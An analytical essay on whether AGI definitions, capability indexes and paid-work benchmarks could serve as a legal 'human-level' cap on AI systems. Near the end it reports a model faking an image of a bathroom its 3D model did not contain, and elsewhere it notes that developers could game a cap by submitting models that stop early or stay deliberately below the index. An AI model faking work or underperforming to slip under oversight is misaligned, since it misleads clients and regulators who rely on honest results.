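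### A third reference group from the same company

Google DeepMind researchers changed the reference group again in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. People and systems would get the same tasks, instructions and tools.

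The company's researchers have thus proposed comparing AI with skilled adults (2023), with either adults in general or experts (January 2026), and with adults who finished secondary school (March 2026). These standards may not differ much for reading comprehension. In chemistry, a model at the 60th percentile of adults who finished secondary school would exceed a cap set at that group's median but fall far short of one set at the median for skilled adults.

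Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten as matching almost anyone in it. They consider a stronger test, requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample on every faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This is a good reason not to set the ceiling at the best human performer, since testing a few more people could raise the highest score.

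Few people are above the median in every faculty. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be. By symmetry, one in 11 would be below the median in every faculty, so ten in 11 would be above it in at least one. A cap that ruled out a system for exceeding the median in even one faculty would therefore rule out most high-school graduates if it applied to them.

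The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, so the framework does not yet show where any real system stands. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to build better ones.

### The ten-ability score

The second definition does come with scores for real models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from about a century of mental test results by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of 16, from which Hendrycks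 and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
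| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The points come from narrower tasks. Mathematics has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Long-term memory storage includes recalling what a user said yesterday or keeping to a format agreed last week. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and judge by hand whether a system can do each task. This makes it harder to inflate a score by training on the test, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

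Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still took its figures from the original table.

No ability can earn more than 10 points, however far a system exceeds the well-educated adult. If aₖ is the number of points that ability k would deserve on a scale with no upper limit, the total is

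Score = Σ min(10, aₖ), summed over the ten abilities

and 100 minus the score is the sum of the shortfalls. The score therefore measures what is missing. GPT-5 lacks 43 points: 10 in memory storage, 7 in speed, 6 each in working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 4 in hearing, 3 in reasoning and 1 in knowledge. In mathematics it has nothing left to gain. A later model that could settle famous open problems would get the same 10 points for the subject.

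A system that was superhuman at nine abilities but scored zero on the tenth would get 90%, the same as a system that only just met the bar at nine. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. They worry that the total makes an impaired system look too capable. For a cap, the more serious error is that the same score can make an extremely capable system look unfinished.

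Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total, the system with nine superhuman abilities would score 70%. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up points lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would fit the comparison better, and it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero because each scores zero on at least one ability.

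### Both definitions as ceilings

Suppose a law forbids any system that reaches Level 2 on the DeepMind scale, and that reaching it requires passing 90% of tasks. The law would forbid a system that was slightly better than the median skilled adult at every task, but allow one that was better than every living person at 85% of tasks and useless at the rest because it could not form lasting memories. A law against scoring 100% on the ten-ability scale would also allow the second system, and would forbid one that met the bar in all ten abilities without exceeding it in any.

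Lowering the limit does not solve the problem. If the limit were 60%, GPT-5 would be 3 points below it. Giving GPT-5 a full long-term memory would raise its score to 67% and make it illegal, but no improvement in its mathematics would raise its score.

A rule that discouraged better memory might make systems easier to control, but developers can work around a missing ability without earning the points for it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe models that read very long inputs to make up for poor memory storage and search documents to make up for unreliable recall. They consider long inputs inefficient and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They may be right, but a system can also do harm on tasks that take less time.

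*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits the ten-ability definition with fixing its list in advance, so that nobody can declare AGI based on a few favourable tests. That protection does not help with a cap, because a developer wants to stay under it. The paper also finds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. The answer could determine whether a model gets the points for memory if it consults its notes only when the user tells it to.

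Neither group of researchers claims that danger begins at the AGI threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure might arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues (2023) associate concerns about existential risk mostly with Levels 4 and 5, and expect the risks below Level 3 to come mainly from what people do with AI. A regulator who followed their view and banned general systems at Level 4 could still allow a system that outperforms everyone at 89 tasks out of 100.

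A regulator could use the DeepMind scale to cap an AI's strongest abilities, because the scale has levels above the human median and applies them to single tasks as well. A rule against Level 5 performance on listed tasks would be clear enough, although without a list it would ban AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than leading scientists can. The ten-ability score only goes up to the level of a well-educated adult, so a regulator who wanted to limit superhuman performance would need a different measure.

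### Must AGI match every human ability?

Critics often complain that demanding definitions of AGI exclude most people. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. But their sample tasks include calculus, the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, mental rotation of shapes and judging musical notes. Very few educated adults can do all of these, though many can do each one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this in part by explaining that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, not someone with a college degree.

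A high bar is reasonable for forecasting what AI might do to the world, because most discoveries and most serious feats of engineering come from people well above average. But 100% is not a human-level cap in the ordinary sense. If most educated adults would score below 100%, a system could become more complete than they are before reaching the cap. Setting the cap at a typical person's score would require testing people on the same ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues cite this definition among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

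Other critics think the bar is too high and that AI has already passed any fair one. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that the language models of the time already had the most important property, generality. Morris and colleagues replied that performance matters too, and that a model is not yet good enough if it can attempt mathematics and programming but often gets them wrong.

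That reply has lost force as the models have improved. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) renewed the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models met the first two, and they do not require the third for general intelligence.

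Under this approach, we judge machines as we judge each other. We credit a colleague with general intelligence without first testing her memory and reactions, and we still consider a person with severe amnesia generally intelligent. On this view, a system can lack one ability and still be generally intelligent, whereas under the ten-ability definition the same gap means that the system is not AGI.

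*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing, and finds their question more of a problem than their answer. Conflating the two would matter a great deal in a statute, because two bans could both use the phrase "human-level AI" and cover different systems. A ban based on Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence would have covered the leading models of February 2026, while one based on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI would not have covered GPT-5, which was 43 points short of it only months earlier.

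In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject the human standard altogether. They argue that people seem general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Evolution equipped us for a limited set of tasks that helped our ancestors survive. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. On this argument, human level is an arbitrary point on the scale of possible chess ability.

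Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected in December 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They argued that human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

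Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what "general" means. People are more general than a chess program, but they are specialised relative to the space of all computable tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues are less persuasive when they argue that the DeepMind definition is unfeasible because no finite system could perform so well on so many tasks. Level 2 requires only the median skilled adult's performance on most human cognitive tasks, which are a large but limited set.

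Their argument weakens the case for using human level as a milestone more than the case for using it as a cap. The case for a cap depends on people being able to supervise work they could have done themselves, which could hold even if people are objectively bad at chess. It doesn't require that people be general or that their abilities mark a natural boundary.

The measure that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, how quickly a system learns new tasks, poses a greater problem for a cap. They prefer it because no checklist of present skills could be complete. Morris and colleagues also count the ability to learn as essential, but their levels still record how well a system performs when tested. A system that tested below a cap on present performance in every field would comply, even if an afternoon of practice could take it above the cap in any of them. To prevent this, the cap would also have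 to limit how fast a system learns, or require a new test whenever the system had learned something.

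## Human groups placed on a single capability index

The ten-ability score cannot rise above the level of a proficient adult, so it cannot be used to limit how far a system exceeds that level. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A law could set its ceiling at a point on this scale, but calling that point "human level" requires knowing where people fall on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* attempts to place people on the ECI scale.

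### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. Old models score close to zero on the newest tests and new models score close to 100% on the old ones, so models released years apart often have no useful test in common. Examiners face the same problem when students take different exams. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together.

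Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%.

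The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at telling similar models apart near its difficulty, but it covers a narrower range of ECI scores.

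Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, so the second must be about 2 units harder. Model Y has taken only the second and scores 73%, which puts it about 1 unit above that benchmark and 3 units above Model X. The formula predicts that Y would score about 95% on the first benchmark.

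A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to connect the benchmarks to one another.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The published ECI uses larger numbers. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a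 range of plausible values.

These ranges are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, GPT-5.1 has an ECI of 150.25, with an interval of roughly 149 to 152, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.93, with an interval of roughly 147 to 153. A cap at 150 would forbid GPT-5.1 and permit Claude Opus 4.5, although the data do not show which is more capable. A model's value can also shift when results for other models are added, because Epoch AI estimates all the values jointly.

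### The case for one number

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The correlation is nearly as high between different kinds of benchmark (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests (0.79).

Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden causes behind many scores, also finds one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of around 80% by Ruan and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used the data behind the ECI, found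 a lower share of about half.

Some of this agreement arises only because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years will show high correlations even if the tests measure different things. Pimpale and colleagues found evidence that this is not the full explanation. For 38 models and six benchmarks, they predicted the scores on each benchmark from a general factor calculated on the other five. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for predictions from the computing power used in training and 14.6 for predictions from the release date.

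The index also agrees with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task a model can complete. Capability on the scale built by Ho and colleagues explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress hardly changed.

One number is therefore a good summary for comparing AI models with each other. Using it for a human-level cap also assumes that people's scores follow the same pattern as the models' scores, which none of these studies tested. Epoch AI notes that the index reflects how difficult tasks are on average for AI models, not for humans.

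### People on the scale

The Policy Lab added people to the index by treating each human group as another model in the data. It gathered published human scores, sorted them into groups and estimated a capability for each group. For its main results, it dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mostly technical and scientific tests, and added a benchmark on professional finance.

| Group | Position | Main scores behind it | GPT-5 (2.81) under a cap here |
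|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 88.4% on ScienceQA (school science) | Forbidden |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 96.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 40% on MATH level 5 (competition mathematics), 72.4% on OSWorld (computer use) | Forbidden |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU | Forbidden |
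| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 79.6% on PRBench Finance | Permitted |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 90% on MATH level 5, 90% on GeoBench (finding where a photograph was taken) | Permitted |

GPT-5 scores 2.81 here, compared with 2.65 in the original paper, because the set of benchmarks is different. A cap at the level of one expert would have forbidden GPT-5, while a cap at the level of an expert committee would have permitted it with a margin of 0.16 units. That margin is less than four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

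The evidence for the human positions is thin. Most groups have only two to four scores, as the Policy Lab acknowledges, and several of these are poor measures of the group as a whole. The skilled generalists' 40% on competition mathematics comes from one doctoral student in computer science. Their 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is low partly because of how its questions were selected. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

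The committee's position on the index is no more certain. Its 79.6% in finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a score on the test. Its 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one team solved, so each team may have scored lower. The teams had only four and a half hours and might have done better with more time.

The "top performers" are a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player on GeoBench, two people with quite different skills. There is no evidence that either could match the other's score. GeoBench is also one of the benchmarks that fit the single scale worst. Ho and colleagues found that Google's models did better on it than their general capability predicted, and that several Claude models did worse.

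Both scores are close to the top of the S-curve, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts someone 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 98% puts them 3.9 units above it. That 1.7-unit difference is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the top performers. A few careless mistakes or errors in the answer key could therefore move a cap set at this level by the equivalent of two or three years of AI progress.

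### Why average people ranked above experts

When the Policy Lab included all the benchmarks, average humans scored higher on the index than both skilled generalists and domain experts. For its main results, it removed eight benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. Many of them test common sense or visual reasoning, which are easy for people and have historically been hard for AI models.

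The index rates tasks by how difficult they are for AI models, so people earn a high position for doing things they find trivial. For example, under Epoch AI's published difficulty and slope for ARC-AGI, the average crowd worker's score of 77% corresponds to an ECI of about 151, slightly above GPT-5. On VPCT, a test of simple visual physics, three volunteers got everything right.

Average people had many scores on easy tests but few on hard ones. Skilled generalists and experts had mostly taken hard science tests, where even good candidates make mistakes, and the data included almost no expert scores on the easy tests. The fitting procedure therefore had little evidence that an expert can also do what an average person can.

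The Policy Lab checked this explanation by filling in some of the missing scores. It assumed that skilled generalists and experts would score 100% on any benchmark where average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than they should. The Policy Lab thinks the remaining error probably comes from missing data too, since average people have no scores on the hardest benchmarks.

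Better data would probably put the human groups in the right order, but it would not make a single index fit both people and AI models. Average people scored 34.5% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 77% on ARC-AGI. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern, scoring high on exam questions and low on puzzles. Because of this jaggedness, no single capability value on a scale shared with the models can reproduce both of an average person's results, however many people take the tests.

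Removing the eight benchmarks hides this problem because many of them test the tasks on which the two patterns differ most. This is reasonable for tracking progress in technical subjects, and the Policy Lab limits its main claims to those. Using the reduced set for a cap, however, amounts to deciding that common sense and visual reasoning do not count. It would also move a limit set at "average human" from above the experts to two units below them.

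A reader of the post objected that the claims could not be true in any ordinary sense, since average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The reader argued that the results show only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The Policy Lab replied that a model that matches experts on a benchmark cannot necessarily replace them at work, but that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models. It also said it planned to add more scales, which should make clear that models do not exceed experts at everything.

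The results support a claim about how well systems answer closed questions with known answers, but the label "domain expert" suggests that they can do an expert's job. A law that used the Policy Lab's labels would ban a system that matched experts on an exam, even if it couldn't do their jobs.

### The forecast for top performers

The Policy Lab extended the trend of the three best models in a straight line. The line passes average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024, domain experts in May 2025 and top performers in October 2027. These dates imply progress of about 0.82 units a year. The 95% confidence interval for the October 2027 date runs from May 2027 to March 2028.

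That interval leaves out uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale, which is probably larger than the uncertainty about the trend. If they belong 0.75 units higher, which is the difference between scores of 90% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the forecast would be 11 months later, in September 2028.

A straight line also assumes that equal distances on the scale are equally hard to cover. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. This objection matters less for a cap than for a forecast, because a cap only requires knowing whether a model is above or below the limit.

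In December 2026 the line stands at about 3.8, still 0.7 units below the top performers. But AI has already surpassed them in part of mathematics. The Policy Lab's examples of top performers include Fields Medal winners, none of whom had proved the Riemann hypothesis. As Williams reported, Claude and an Anthropic mathematician proved it in November 2026, eleven months before the forecast date.

The best people are still ahead in other areas. Four professional forecasters finished above every bot in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, and in September 2026 the best model still read clocks less accurately than ordinary people. Even if the forecast turns out to be exactly right about the index, it won't show when AI will pass the best people at any particular task. A cap at 4.53 would allow any model on the trend line in December 2026, even if it could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

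### One factor or several

Some studies of AI models find more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, which is the basic skill of predicting text. Its lead author, Ryan Burnell, later led Google DeepMind's work on ten faculties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the 2023 study sampled only 29 models. It also describes later work on different benchmarks that found two factors. One combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge, and the other strongly affected every benchmark.

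These results are compatible with a dominant general factor. The number of factors researchers find depends on which benchmarks and models they include, and a narrow set of benchmarks can make ability look simpler than it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% result as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes tests of more distinct and basic abilities.

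Epoch AI found a second factor in the ECI data, though it was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents, such as in simulated office jobs, but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one individually. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world.

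The effect of a cap on the index depends on which explanation is right. If a general factor causes the correlations between abilities, limiting the index would limit every ability that depends on that factor. If the correlations depend on what developers choose to work on, a cap would give developers a reason to choose differently. A developer could keep its index below the limit by neglecting fields that its customers do not care about, and put all its effort into one valuable or dangerous skill. The evidence for a single factor comes from models whose developers mostly wanted high scores everywhere, so it cannot show how well the index would work under a cap.

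A single strength raises the index only slightly. Suppose a system takes ten benchmarks of equal difficulty, each with a slope of 1, and scores 50% on each. If it improves to 100% on one of them, its estimated capability rises by about 0.2 units, or four to five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. Any ability beyond that perfect score adds nothing to the estimate. In this simple case the index ranks systems in the same order as their average scores, so it has the same weakness as a cap on the mean. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

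Separate indexes for each field would help. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes one for mathematics, one for software engineering and one for cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. A regulator could cap the cybersecurity index alone, although it would still need to find out how human experts score on it.

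The general index requires results from at least four benchmarks, so a cap on it could not apply to a model tested on fewer. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity ECI but no general one.

### Formal limits on combining scores

Any rule for turning many results into one verdict involves compromises, and some of these are mathematically unavoidable. The best-known result is a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. Suppose several voters each rank three or more candidates, and a rule turns their rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow asked for four things:

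- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on their views of C.
- No single voter always gets their way.

He proved that no rule meets all four conditions and always produces a consistent ranking. The theorem applies to benchmarks if the models are treated as the candidates and the tests as the voters.

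It applies to rankings of three or more candidates, so it does not stop a regulator from comparing one system with one human group. With only two candidates, counting which of them wins on more tests satisfies all four conditions, apart from ties. But a regulator has to judge many systems, and its verdicts can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a cap forbids any system that beats the human group on most tests, and the results are as follows:

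| Place | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Humans | System B | System C |
| Second | System B | System C | Humans |
| Third | System C | Humans | System B |

Under the cap, the regulator bans System C because it beats the humans on tests 2 and 3, and permits System B because it beats them only on test 2. Yet System B beats System C on two of the three tests.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A rule that uses scores can avoid the problem, but someone has to decide how much a point on one test is worth on another. The ECI uses scores, with weights that depend on the data. It does not satisfy the third condition, because adding a model to the data can change the estimates for all the others. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the difficulty and slope of each benchmark before judging new models. Epoch AI already keeps these values fixed when it calculates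 most of its field-specific indexes.

Zhang and Hardt applied the comparison with voting to real benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). For collections of tests that produce an overall ranking, they measured how much the tests disagreed and how easily irrelevant changes altered the ranking. The more the tests disagreed, the less stable the ranking was. A varied collection therefore covers more abilities than a collection of near-identical tests, but its ranking is less stable.

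Their finding concerns rankings, which do not matter under a fixed cap. But disagreement between tests also affects a cap, because when a system's scores differ across tests, whether it exceeds the cap can depend on how the tests are weighted. Suppose a system scores 90% on one test and 40% on another, and the cap is an average of 60%. The system's average is 65%, which is over the cap. If someone splits the second test into two halves of equal difficulty and counts each as a full test, the average falls to about 57%, which is under the cap. If the system had scored 65% on both tests, the split would have made no difference. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness too, since splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight.

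In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the tasks used to judge it. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He then proves that the same system can count as AGI under one distribution and not under another. To do this, he takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and compares a distribution containing only the first with one containing only the second.

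The same argument applies to a human-level cap. A system that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at reading clocks could fall above or below the cap, depending on how many of the tasks involve each skill. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a theoretical definition, partly because people vary so much and nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks. A legislature could still specify which people and tasks to use, just as a driving test specifies manoeuvres without defining good driving.

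The mix of tasks in the index would have to match how people use the system. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different method of evaluation, points out that an aggregate score assumes that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. That assumption was reasonable for a system with one job, but general-purpose models do a huge and growing range of tasks. A system could meet a cap because it was below human level on the official mix, but that result would be irrelevant if a customer used the system only for hacking.

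Majumdar's theorem is also weaker than his claim that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can reverse a verdict. If the definition allows a system to fail 10% of tasks and it currently fails none, more than 10% of the weight has to move to tasks that it fails. Small changes matter only when the system is already near the limit. At a failure rate of 9.9%, moving slightly more than 0.1% of the weight would reverse the verdict. Systems whose developers aim to stay just under a cap would often be that close to the limit.

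Another of his theorems is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI from its description. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a classic result about what programs can determine about other programs. This hardly affects a cap based on a finite list of timed tests, because an examiner can run the system on all of them. But it means nobody should expect to certify a system's behaviour on every possible task by reading its code.

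For designing a cap, Majumdar's most useful theorem is that a system's lowest possible average across all mixes of tasks equals its score on its worst task. By the same reasoning, its highest possible average equals its score on its best task, because a mix can consist of that task alone. A cap that must hold for every use therefore has to limit the system's score on its best task. Any more lenient cap has to specify the tasks and their weights, and the system may then exceed human level on a different mix.

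## Paid work as the measure of human level

Any human-level cap that averages over tasks needs a list of tasks and a weight for each. Paid work provides both, because employers and clients decide which tasks are worth paying for, and wages show roughly how much they value each one. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses economic value this way when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons now test models on work instead of exam questions.

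### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. An occupation met this condition if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by each task's importance and frequency.

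Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. An expert needs about seven hours to complete one.

Other experts in the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they rank without being told which came from a person. One comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect because the output of one model, Grok, sometimes included its name. Graders also agree only 71% of the time.

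In the original study of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50% is slightly below parity. If graders call a share t of comparisons ties, a model as good as the professionals should score (1 + t)/2, which is 55% when a tenth are ties. GPT-5.2 was above parity unless graders called more than about 42% of its comparisons ties. OpenAI also accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied, so a cap at GDPval parity would be above the typical worker's level in these occupations.

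The score shows how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model far better than every professional would get the same 100% as one that narrowly beat them all. The overall score also averages across occupations. In 2025 the strongest models were close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale work but well behind in some other sectors.

A model's score also depends on how much work it does on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs an adapted version of GDPval that ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Under a cap, a developer could exploit this by submitting a model that stops working early.

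### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval tasks are pieces of a job, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

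An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, when nearly all the AI work was plainly inadequate. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

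| Date | Best agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A cap at 50% would still permit Fable 5.2, but another gain half as large as the last one would exceed it.

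Some of the rise up to July came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The budget per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A regulator would have to specify the budget as well as the score.

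Enforcement would also need human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a view of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge has to open the 3D model file to catch this.

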